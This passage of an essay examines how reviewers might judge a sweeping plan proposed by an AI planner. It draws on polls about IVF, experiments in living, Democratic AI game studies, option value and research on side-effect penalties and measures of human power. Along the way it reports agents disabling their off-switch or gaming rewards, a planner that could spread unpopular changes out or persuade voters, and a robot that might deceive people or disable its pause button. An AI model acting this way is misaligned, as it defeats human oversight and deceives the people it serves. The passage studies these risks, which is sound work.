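| 0.5 | 10% | 5 | They approve every year |

The calculation does not include the direction of the change. People who would stop a plan in year seven will approve all of it if it runs at half the speed and takes sixty years. In this model, then, approval at every step shows that the change was slow enough, but not whether it was good. If developers trained a planner to win yearly votes, it could learn to spread unpopular plans over more years.

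It could also learn to raise *k* by persuading people to adjust faster. In the discussion about 2029 and 2030, the commenter imagined people deciding in advance which influences they wanted. He admitted that this might be hard, because people's views develop partly through competition with one another, and they may struggle to separate the social influences they want from manipulation by rivals with AI advisers.

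### Learning or erosion?

In *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they were parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way and was happy. She doesn't say whether he learned that such a life is better than it looks or lost the standard by which he used to judge it.

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures decline from there. He mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark. A later study of fishers in the Gulf of California found that the oldest could name about five times as many depleted species as the youngest. The younger fishers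 didn't know what had been lost, so their lower baseline didn't reflect a decision that a sea with fewer fish was acceptable.

Good records can largely correct this mistake, because the younger fishers presumably want plenty of fish as much as their grandfathers did. Memory would also help in the example plan, since most people who remember life today would still be alive in year thirty. But if their values had changed too, they could read an accurate account of an election and feel no regret, because records can show what they gave up but can't establish whether it mattered.

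In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, is a better test, because pollsters asked about it before and after it became possible. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was against God's will. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England on July 25, 1978. Less than two weeks later, Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults. It found that 60% favoured IVF, 28% opposed it, and 53% said they would use it if they couldn't otherwise have a child (Kiefer 2003, *Gallup Brain*).

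People often tell this as a story of horror giving way to acceptance. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* calls that a rewriting of history by people who now face public opposition to cloning and designer babies, and says the public greeted the birth with joy. The two polls can't settle which account is right because they asked different questions. Gallup's question was hardly neutral, since it contrasted "not natural" with the hope of a child for couples who couldn't have one.

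If opinion did change in the last few weeks, it changed too fast for slow erosion to be the main cause. People had worried that handling the egg would produce an abnormal baby, and they now had one healthy baby as evidence. *A Baby Named Louise* reports that doctors ran more than sixty tests on her in her first days to convince sceptics. Brown has wondered what would have happened to IVF if she had had a disability. A single birth is weak evidence about safety, so the public may also have been responding to an appealing child. *Looking into the Test Tube* says a television film lingered on her blue eyes and chubby limbs, associating IVF with family happiness. But the film was shot when she was six weeks old, a month after Gallup had found its majority.

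What happened afterwards is more informative. In Australia, Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003), in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, reviewed fourteen surveys and found that approval of IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Opinion about related practices went in several directions:

| Practice (Australia) | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
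| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 45% approved (1982) | 65% approved (1993) |
| Surrogacy | 32% approved, payment not mentioned (1982) | 53% approved if unpaid, 30% if commercial (1993) |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7% approved (1993) | 31% approved (2000) |
| IVF to choose a child's sex | 31% strongly disapproved (2007) | 40% strongly disapproved (2016) |

The last row comes from *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia*. People kept distinguishing between these practices, and some of their objections hardened. That looks more like learning than being worn down by familiarity, which should have made them more relaxed about all of the practices. But people can be more familiar with some practices than others. By the early 2000s nearly two in every hundred Australian babies came from IVF, so most people probably knew of one, while few had met a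 paid surrogate.

Some questions about IVF were also still open after 46 years of its use. According to Beliefnet, Gallup found in 2024 that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but Illinois Baptist reports from the same poll that only 49% accepted the destruction of unused embryos. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) reports that four in ten Americans neither favoured nor opposed making such destruction illegal. Reviewers may therefore be wrong to expect that citizens will form a preference about the example plan just by living with it for thirty years.

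For better evidence than a rising approval rate, reviewers could ask whether the people who accept a change can still state the old objection and answer it. With an accurate planner, they could also run a test that history doesn't allow. They could ask it to forecast the same society taking equally small steps in the opposite direction, towards more elections and less time in the simulated environments. If citizens would approve those thirty steps just as readily, their approval follows habit. If they would refuse in year four, their approval of the example plan probably reflects something about the plan. Even then, their values might not have changed legitimately, since propaganda can also push people in only one direction.

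### Losing the power to refuse

Yearly votes are useful only if people can still say no in year ten. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people might lose that power without anyone taking it from them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI systems take over more of this work, they have less to lose by ignoring people. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, and an organisation that refuses to replace people may lose to a competitor that does. If current trends and incentives continue, this could happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden breakthrough.

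*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws one such path as a flowchart, in which AI systems displace people from paid jobs and people can then no longer afford what they need to survive. The paper concludes that much of the risk management would have to come late in the sequence, for example by meeting people's needs. This would prevent destitution, but people could still be powerless. Under the example plan, everybody gets a house, but a citizen who objects to the allocation system has no wages to withhold and no minister to vote out.

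The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is open to doubt, because people tend to notice when they are losing their livelihoods, and a general strike or a change of government could greatly disrupt that progress. The objection is good for the early stages but weaker later, once nobody depends on the work of the people who would strike.

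The commenter who proposed asking people in 2029 about 2030 is more hopeful, and imagines AI systems defending people and giving them time, so that human wisdom doesn't have to grow as fast as machine ability. Kulveit and colleagues also think the outcome is avoidable, but they expect that avoiding it will take international coordination, regulation and a good deal of new research. Reviewers of a particular plan can at least ask the planner for the last year in which citizens could still stop it. If that is year twelve, any approval citizens give later may be sincere but no longer protects anyone.

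### How fast can values move?

Public opinion on moral questions can change a lot within a lifetime. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958 and 94% in 2021, but approval didn't pass 50% until the 1990s. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s, or a little under two points a year. The Australian figures on donor sperm for lesbian women rose by more than three points a year, which is unusually fast.

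Technology may soon change faster than opinion can adjust. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. If opinion needed forty years to adjust to one large social change, people could face several more before they had adjusted to the first. IVF suggests that people can adjust much faster when their main worry is factual and events quickly resolve it, as healthy births did. But evidence of that kind wouldn't settle whether people should govern themselves.

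The example plan might even slow the adjustment. Opinion about marriage changed partly because older people died and younger people with different views replaced them. If aging ended, this replacement would stop, and everyone would have to change their own mind while the world changed faster than before.

Waiting for values to catch up can harm people who need the change sooner. In the 1970s the American government put a moratorium on federal funding for IVF research, and The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* notes that federal money was still not available for this kind of work around forty years after Louise Brown's birth. A childless woman of 38 could not wait ten years for the public to feel comfortable. Delaying a treatment that ended aging would do far more harm. In a rich country of ten million, about 100,000 people die each year. If the treatment would prevent 80,000 of those deaths,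 a ten-year delay would result in 800,000 preventable deaths, and none of those people would be alive in year thirty to judge whether the caution had been worthwhile.

A government doesn't have to introduce every part of the plan at the same speed. It could offer the treatment for aging at once, let people use the simulated environments as they liked, and keep elections until citizens had seen the allocation system run a few towns' housing for a decade. This seems much better than a uniform pace, because most people already have strong reasons to want more healthy years and few have a settled view about living without elections. But the parts affect one another. If people stop dying while families still pass on houses by inheritance, the young may wait indefinitely for a home, and they will want the new allocation system long before anyone has had time to judge it.

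## Can a new way of living be tried locally first?

If the planner's allocation system ran one town's housing for ten years, reviewers elsewhere could visit, talk to the tenants and compare them with people in the next town, instead of having to imagine the arrangement.

John Stuart Mill thought societies should learn this way. In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that fallible people need different experiments of living for the same reason they need different opinions, and that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". The experiments must not injure anyone else. *When Experiments in Living Go Awry* (Swan, 2007) explains that Mill otherwise opposed interfering with a neighbour's choices, even those he thought people could reasonably despise.

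Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, uses Mill's own life to show how living in a certain way can provide evidence of its worth. Mill's father had brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty, Mill realised that he would not be happy even if every reform he was working for succeeded, and he became depressed. He began to recover when a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel moved him to tears. Later he paid more attention to his feelings, and reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him further. On Anderson's account, Bentham's theory failed the test because Mill had lived by it faithfully and it could neither explain his misery nor identify what would help, while a theory that ranked some pleasures above others could do both.

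A follower of Bentham could reply that Mill had simply lacked pleasure and happened to find some in Wordsworth. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, is struck by how first-personal this kind of experiment is. A theory that failed Mill might suit someone with a different temperament, so reviewers would want many people to try a new way of life.

Karl Popper's case for small reforms is more practical. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he describes a "piecemeal engineer" who makes small adjustments, compares the results with what he expected, and avoids reforms too complicated for him to tell which change caused which result. The example plan instead changes many things at once. If people seemed listless in year ten, the cause could be the simulated environments, the missing elections or the prospect of living for centuries. Trying each part in a different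 town would help to separate these causes, but some changes work only when everyone makes them together. For example, Sweden switched to driving on the right overnight in 1967, and a trial in one town would have caused accidents at its borders.

Popper's argument depends heavily on our ignorance of what reforms will do, and an accurate planner would remove that ignorance. Anderson's argument doesn't depend heavily on it. Mill knew what Bentham's theory recommended but still had to live by it to find out what was wrong with it. A town that tried part of the example plan would likewise test its values more than the planner's forecast.

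### When has an experiment failed?

In 1825 the manufacturer Robert Owen bought the town of New Harmony, Indiana, and invited people to live there cooperatively. The community broke up within about two years. Owen's son blamed the members, who included idlers and swindlers as well as enthusiasts. Josiah Warren, who had lived there, blamed the suppression of individuality. Better members might have succeeded if the son was right, but Warren's explanation implies that the idea itself was at fault.

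Reviewers should therefore agree in advance on what would count as failure. Anderson's account suggests looking for dissatisfaction that the new way of life can't explain in its own terms. This would be a better sign than a few unhappy residents, since every town has some. Suppose tenants in the housing trial receive exactly the homes they asked for but feel that something is missing until they set up a residents' committee with real decisions to make. That would be evidence that they valued deciding things together for its own sake. It would also be a bad sign if residents stayed only because they couldn't afford to leave, or if the town needed a subsidy that a whole country could not pay itself.

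### A rule that players voted for

People have already tried a very small arrangement designed by an AI system. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people played an investment game online in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, from 2 to 10 depending on the group. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" following a fixed rule divided it among the players.

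The researchers compared the AI system's rule with three rules based on political philosophy. If the richer player contributes 5 of his 10 coins and the others each contribute both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
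| Libertarian | By number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the first, players can contribute nothing and still benefit from what others put in, and contributions fell over time. The second preserves the players' starting inequality. Under the third, the richer player in this example ends the round with 7.5 coins, although he could have kept all 10.

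To train the AI system, Koster and colleagues first built neural networks that imitated people in about 4,000 sets of pilot data. These virtual players voted for whichever rule paid them more relative to the coins they received each round, because this best predicted how real people voted. The system then played many simulated games, adjusting its rule by trial and error to win as many of these votes as it could. The researchers tested the rule on new people, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. The final rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

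Real players then spent ten rounds under the AI system's rule and ten under a rival rule, with the order varied between groups. Afterwards, they voted on which rule to use for a final set of paid rounds.

| Rival | Votes for the AI system's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 (66.2%) |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 (60.8%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 421 of 736 (57.2%) |
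| People trained and paid to win votes as referees | 62.4% (244 players) |

The first three of the study's four experiments involved 4,776 people in Britain and the United States. In the most unequal groups, where the poorer players received 2 or 4 coins, the AI system's rule won only 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from a tie. The rule trained on self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players, who were a majority, but it still lost because the richer player stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off.

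These votes are good evidence of what the players preferred, because they had experienced both rules and twenty rounds of a game don't change what a coin is worth to someone. But residents of a town that tried the example plan might not judge both ways of life by the same standard. Koster and colleagues also warn that a system trained to win majorities could neglect minorities, and say that their results don't support letting AI systems make policy by themselves.

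A later game lasted longer and could end in collapse. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues gave groups of four a shared pool of 200 units. In each round, a rule allocated units from the pool and players decided how much to return. The returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could not exceed 200 units, and the game ended if it ran out. This time the researchers trained an AI system to maximise the total that players took home.

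In the first experiment, 640 people played for 40 rounds. Under equal shares, only 5% of groups reached the end with all four players still receiving a share. When shares were proportional to what each player had last returned, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under the AI system's rule, 65% lasted, and just over half of those still included everyone. This rule cut off people who returned nothing for a few rounds and then brought them back with a generous offer. Players earned about 150% more than under the best of the older rules.

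The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated this one. It shared the pool almost equally when the pool was nearly full and otherwise rewarded the players who had returned the most. A retrained version of the AI system earned players more than the simpler rule did, but players preferred the simpler rule and called it fairer and easier to understand. The instructions may partly account for this preference, because they explained how the simpler rule worked but described only what the AI system aimed to do.

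*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines whether a learned rule can sustain cooperation in a network where each member is also a local resource pool. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and describes it as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. None of these experiments required participants to live in housing assigned by a rule.

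### Why a successful town can mislead

People who move to a town to try the example plan will probably like it more than others would. The government could let many towns apply and choose among them by lottery, then compare the winners with the losers. This would show what the plan did for towns that wanted it, though not how it would suit towns that never applied.

The surrounding country also helps the trial work. The allocation system can use what people nearby pay for gardens and shorter journeys to work to estimate which a family would rather have. That information would disappear if the whole country abolished prices. A town without elections would still have an elected national government to rescue it if the system treated people badly.

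Some benefits of a local trial may come at the expense of people outside it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, studied a French programme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to be helped (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then chose at random who would get the help. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they seemed to come partly at the expense of job seekers who weren't helped, particularly where jobs were scarce. Overall, the programme had very little net benefit.

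A simpler experiment could have missed this. Suppose 200 of a town's 1,000 job seekers would find work without any programme. The government helps 500 of the 1,000, and 120 of those find work, as do 80 of the other 500. The programme seems to raise a person's chances from 16% to 24%, but the same number of people find work as would have without it. The loss to the people who weren't helped shows up only in a comparison with similar towns where nobody received help and 20% found work. A housing trial could mislead in the same way if the town's waiting lists were short because it had attracted builders from neighbouring towns.

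Local trials can also make a plan look worse than it would be if it were widely adopted. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, whose adoption jumps once enough people have one. Simulated environments might similarly be lonely for the first thousand residents but delightful once there are ten million. Other effects, good or bad, take decades to appear. A town that closed its council might manage well for ten years because the residents still knew how to organise a protest, but do much worse once that generation had gone.

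An accurate planner could forecast all of these effects, so reviewers would not be misled about waiting lists. They could still misread the residents' opinions. A tenant who says she is glad not to pay rent is judging a town where the surrounding area still uses prices and she can vote out the government. She may have no opinion about a country without prices or a government she can vote out.

### What one town could try

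| Part of the example plan | What a town could try | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation by AI systems | Assigning houses and handling complaints | Allocating goods in a country with no prices |
| No elections | Closing the town council | Losing the vote for a national government |
| Simulated environments | Evenings or working weeks spent there | Living in a society where hardly anyone remains outside |
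| The end of aging | Ten more healthy years | Life at 140, and a country with few children |

Time partly explains the last row. A woman who was ninety when the trial began would need fifty years to reach 140, which is longer than the plan lasts.

Housing is probably the best place to start, because a tenant who has had a house from the allocation system for five years still remembers paying rent and can compare the two. Spending most of one's waking life in simulated environments is much more likely to change what a person wants, so her favourable report would raise the reviewers' original doubt about whether to trust people the plan has changed. They could reduce this doubt by asking some residents to leave after two years and live outside for a year before giving their opinion. But a resident may keep her new values after leaving, and if she misses the simulated environments, the reviewers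 won't know whether she has learned something or merely become used to them.

### Leaving, and growing up inside

Robert Nozick, who devised the experience machine, proposed a way to keep such experiments from becoming national policy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that no single way of life is best for everyone, so the best society would be a framework containing many communities. People could join any community that accepted them and leave when they wanted. A community could adopt strict rules that a national government would have no right to impose, because its members had chosen them and could leave.

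Nozick began with an imaginary case in which anyone can create a world by imagining it, and its inhabitants can leave for worlds that they imagine in turn. Only worlds that nobody wants to leave would last. He acknowledged that real communities differ because they affect their neighbours, and because people need time and money to learn about alternatives and move. Even so, the framework would make the reviewers' job easier, because they would be deciding whether to allow the example plan for people who wanted it rather than whether ten million people should live under it. The neighbours would still have a stake, since a town whose citizens never aged might buy up the surrounding land over a few centuries.

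A right to leave does little for someone with nowhere to go. A family that gave up its house to join the trial would have nothing to sell when it left, and after ten years in simulated environments its members might have no friends outside. The government could set aside a home and a year's income for each household. It should also track those who leave, because their departure makes the town look more successful. If 600 of 1,000 residents like the arrangement and 300 of the other 400 move away, approval among residents rises from 60% to 86% without anyone changing their mind.

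Children born into a trial of a new way of living have not chosen it. Mill restricted his principle of liberty to adults, and Nozick thought children must somehow learn about other ways of life, even though their community might want to shield them from that knowledge. The US Supreme Court faced this conflict in 1972, when it allowed Amish parents, who belong to a traditional Christian community, to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because nobody had asked most of the children whether they wanted to stay in school.

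People don't always approve of the way of life they were born into. On many kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms, children slept in communal houses instead of with their parents. By the late 1990s the kibbutzim had almost entirely abandoned the practice, and some of the parents who demanded the change had grown up in the children's houses. Their objections deserve particular weight because they had lived that way since birth, but they had also been able to see how other Israeli families lived.

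## Can a plan be judged by the choices it leaves open?

The kibbutzim could give up the children's houses because parents were still free to decide. Reviewers might turn this into a test by asking whether people in year thirty of the example plan would still be able to choose something else, rather than whether year thirty is good. They would approve a plan if it kept people safe, able to act and free to change course. They would leave the question of how best to live to people who have had longer to think about it.

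### What is waiting worth?

Economists worked out a precise version of this idea for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that the chance to learn more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible change. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. An official who compares only the average benefits of the road and the forest will build too often, even if he doesn't mind risk, because he ignores what he could learn before cutting down the trees. Option value is the worth of keeping such a choice open until we know more.

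Suppose the example plan is irreversible and is worth either +100 or −60 compared with the present, with equal chances. The forecast is accurate, so the reviewers are unsure only about how good the outcome is. Adopting the plan now is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−60) = 20.

If further study would reveal whether the plan is good, the reviewers could wait and adopt it only if it is. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, minus any loss from the delay, so waiting is better if that loss is less than 30. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates two quantities that people often confuse here: the value of being able to learn, which is 30 regardless of the loss from delay, and the net value of waiting, which is 30 minus that loss and can be negative.

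The value of learning can matter even when expected benefits strongly favour going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a partly hypothetical example about a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Mexico that might help breeders produce a perennial crop. They assume only a 25% chance that preserving its habitat will bring any benefit, so the expected future benefit of preservation is $0.763 billion, compared with $3.111 billion from developing the land. They calculate an option value of $0.328 billion. The owners should therefore leave the land alone for now unless developing it would bring at least that much more in the meantime than preserving it.

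How much the reviewers gain by waiting depends on how they could learn what the example plan is worth.

| How reviewers could learn the plan's value | Adopting now | Waiting or testing, before the cost of delay | Better than adopting now if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study that is always right | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| A study that is right 80% of the time | 20 | 34 | 14 |
| An irreversible trial on 5% of the population | 20 | 48.5 | 28.5 |
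| Only by living under the whole plan | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In the second row, half of all studies are favourable. A favourable study still leaves a 20% chance of −60, so adopting the plan after one is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. In the third row, a bad result harms only the twentieth of the population that took part. In the last row, the reviewers learn nothing by waiting, so they have no reason to wait.

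In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) use "dependent learning" for cases where only making an irreversible change can reveal what the change is worth. An oil company may have to drill off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, whereas a biologist can study a plant without clearing its habitat. Fisher and Hanemann think most decisions about land resemble the biologist's, but they accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for making at least some of the change, and that the right amount depends on how much a small trial would reveal.

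The example plan would belong in the last row if L. A. Paul is right that nobody can learn what such a life is like without living it. This seems too pessimistic, because the planner can forecast how people would rate the life. Much of the remaining doubt is about how much self-government is worth, which people can debate before they give it up. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the plan has a value for reviewers to discover. If they would instead be deciding how to value it, waiting gives them more time to decide but no new information.

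### What an AI system leaves possible

AI researchers have tried to build a similar caution into machines. They usually worry that designers will give a system the wrong goal, and that the system will do something irreversible before the designers correct the mistake.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed a way to measure which situations a system can still reach. The reachability of a situation is the highest expected value of γᴺ that the system can achieve, where *N* is the number of steps it takes to get there and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.9, a situation ten steps away scores 0.35, and one that the system can never reach scores 0. The system's penalty is the average loss of reachability across all situations, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase adds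 to the penalty because the system can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is intact.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at goals instead of situations. They give a system its main task and a set of other goals, which can be random. For each of those goals, *Q* is how well the system could achieve it from then on. The system's reward for an action is

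*R* − λ × (total change in the *Q*s compared with doing nothing) ÷ (total of the *Q*s after doing nothing),

where *R* is the reward for the main task and λ sets how cautious the system is.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for a short cut that breaks a vase. If it did nothing, it could achieve three other goals to the extent of 10, 8 and 6. After the short cut, the figures are 10, 2 and 9. The sizes of the changes add up to 0 + 6 + 3 = 9, which is 0.375 of the original total of 24. Multiplying this by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.25, so the short cut is worth 0.75. If a slower route earns 0.9 and changes none of the figures, the robot takes that route instead.

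The increase from 6 to 9 counts against the robot as much as an equal decrease would. Increases count because a robot that hides so that nobody can switch it off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and its designers lose the chance to correct it.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each of which allowed a different mistake, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it can't be retrieved. A version that planned several steps ahead passed all five tests, while an ordinary learning system failed three. A system using relative reachability failed two. In one, it disabled its off-switch, because staying on didn't reduce what it could reach. In the other, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the system had done nothing. Turner and colleagues expected that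 relative reachability would also have passed if it had used their way of comparing actions with inaction.

The random goals worked surprisingly well. Just five were enough, probably because very different goals tend to depend on the same things, such as unbroken equipment. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose patterns evolve by simple rules.

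These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because their systems were far simpler than today's, but researchers still build on the idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the system runs, which gives formal guarantees about how often the system breaks its limits.

Such penalties would not help reviewers much with the example plan. Ending aging would change what is possible so much that any cautious setting of λ would penalize it heavily, and a catastrophe of the same size would receive an equally large penalty. The measures also protect the machine's ability to achieve goals, on the assumption that its designers will redirect it. A plan could therefore preserve that ability while leaving people unable to do anything without the machine.

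### Measuring human power

Other researchers measure the choices that people have. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the most information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. It is the maximum of *I*(*a*; *s′*), the information shared by her action *a* and the later state of the world *s′*, over all the probabilities she could assign to her actions. If four doors lead to four different rooms, her empowerment is log₂4, or 2 bits. If all four lead to the same room, it is 0, because her choice makes no difference.

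Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, object that this doesn't measure whether people can achieve goals. They propose counting the goals a person could achieve and giving more weight to the ones she could achieve reliably. If *C₁* to *Cₙ* are her chances of achieving each possible goal, her power is

log₂(*C₁*² + *C₂*² + … + *Cₙ*²).

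A person who can achieve either of two goals with certainty has 1 bit of power. A person with a half chance of achieving each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits. These chances depend on how people really behave, including their mistakes, so an option that nobody could find or understand adds little.

This approach should appeal to reviewers who don't know what they want. The AI system tries to make people able to achieve whatever they might come to want. It never tries to learn their actual goals, which Heitzig and Potham think are changeable and hard to identify.

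They tested it in a grid world where a locked door separated a person from the square she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The result is encouraging, but it involved one simulated person and one door. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the formulas and derives more of them from basic principles, but leaves larger tests to a companion paper.

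### Why choices are hard to count

Suppose a citizen today can achieve 1,000 goals for certain. Under the example plan she can achieve 4,000, because she will have centuries to pursue them and can visit any simulated environment she likes. Her power rises from about 10 bits to about 12. Ending elections hardly changes this figure, because one voter in ten million almost never decides who governs. But the ten million citizens together lose the power to remove their rulers. A measure that adds up individuals' abilities can miss a power that people have only as a group.

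Reviewers could add "people can replace the government" to the list as a goal for the whole population, but someone would have to decide how many ordinary goals it is worth. The right to leave a town surely matters more than a wide choice of soap. To weight the choices, reviewers would need a view about which ones matter, and they had hoped to avoid making that judgment.

More options are not always better for the person who has them, either. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their robot would offer a person about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably she picks what she wants and ζ is the exponent in the formula above. With β at 3 and ζ still at 2, the robot would offer about 19 options. Beyond that number, the harm from her mistakes would outweigh the benefit of the extra options.

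Giving one person more power can also leave another with less, as when a landlord's freedom to evict makes a tenant insecure. Heitzig and Potham deal with this by giving priority to people who have the fewest choices. In the version they prefer, if everyone's options are certain, the robot adds up 1 ÷ (number of options) across the population and tries to keep the total low. Reducing someone from two options to one raises the total by a half. However many options the robot gives someone else who already had two, the total falls by less than a half, so the gain can't make up for the loss.

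This is a good safeguard against a plan that leaves some people with nothing. Among people with many options, taking one option from a person can be offset by giving at least two to someone with equally many, or at least five to someone with twice as many. A different setting would favour equality more or less strongly, and the mathematics doesn't determine which setting is fair.

People would misuse some choices. If a citizen in year twenty can design a virus at home, she has more options than anyone has now, but the virus may soon kill her neighbours and end their options. Heitzig and Potham's robot would give a person the means to harm herself only if it expected that she almost certainly wouldn't do so. That rule seems sensible for poison but much less so for mountaineering. Citizens might also vote freely to end elections for good, and reviewers who want to keep choices open would have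 to decide whether to allow that vote.

Any measure of people's power to choose is itself an indicator, so a planner that maximized it could neglect whatever the measure leaves out. Heitzig and Potham expect some unwelcome behaviour from their own robot. It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if true beliefs would make them achieve less. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable its pause button, because a paused robot can't expand anyone's choices. They therefore want the robot to favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one, and they ask independent researchers to look for faults in the whole approach.

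Reviewers could avoid some of these problems by using a measure of power only to reject any plan that leaves a large group of people with almost no say over their own lives.

### Leaving the decision to later people

Keeping choices open is no use if someone else decides the future first. Paul Christiano has addressed this worry with his strategy-stealing assumption, named after a proof that in some games the first player can always copy a winning strategy.

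Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* begins with a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI systems with goals that people don't share, controls 1% of all resources and people control the other 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that people could then divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people would keep their 99%. Christiano's more general assumption is that people can copy any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the distant future.

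People who copied it would gain flexible influence, such as money or knowledge, which is useful for almost any purpose. They could therefore compete now and decide later what they were competing for. Christiano and colleagues rely on this hope when they propose leaving the hard questions to future people. In the meantime, an AI system would gather flexible influence, and it would have to plan for the distant future only if its rivals did.

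They expect this to work if an honest system is as clever as its rivals and the assumptions behind their delegation chain hold. The most doubtful assumption is that the system can look after people while it gathers influence. People need food, clean air and protection from manipulation, and a rival system with no people to look after can put the same resources into growth. People lose little by being careful if meeting those needs takes few resources, but if it takes many, the most cautious societies may fall behind.

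A planner of this kind would probably not propose the example plan. It might offer the treatment for aging, set resources aside and leave elections alone. Reviewers would still need to ask who could spend those resources, because influence that AI systems hold on people's behalf keeps choices open only if people can take it back.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a deliberate wait. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity first make itself safe from destruction, then take as long as it needs to work out what sort of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the long reflection. Most people would spend it living lives much better than ours while the debate continued.

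Robin Hanson, who suspects that modern values are drifting, thinks the long reflection is a bad idea, partly because it would take something like a world government to stop anyone from acting early. Such a government might not step aside afterward. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill accepts the paradox that a society may have to fix some rules permanently to keep everything else open.

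In his more recent work, MacAskill is less confident that waiting would be enough. In the *Better Futures* essays of 2025, some of them written with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that the best futures are a narrow target, and that a society could seem wonderful and still fall far short of what it could have been. He also doubts that people who reflected freely would all reach the same view, and places some hope in bargains between people who still disagree. In 2026 he used the word "viatopia" for a society that has not chosen its final form but is well placed to reach a very good one.

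A viatopia would be easier for reviewers to recognise than a utopia. They know what it is like for people with different views to argue without fear, and could ask whether that still happens in year thirty. But if MacAskill's doubts are right, people might wait a century and still disagree about whether the example plan is worth +100 or −60.

### The cost of delay

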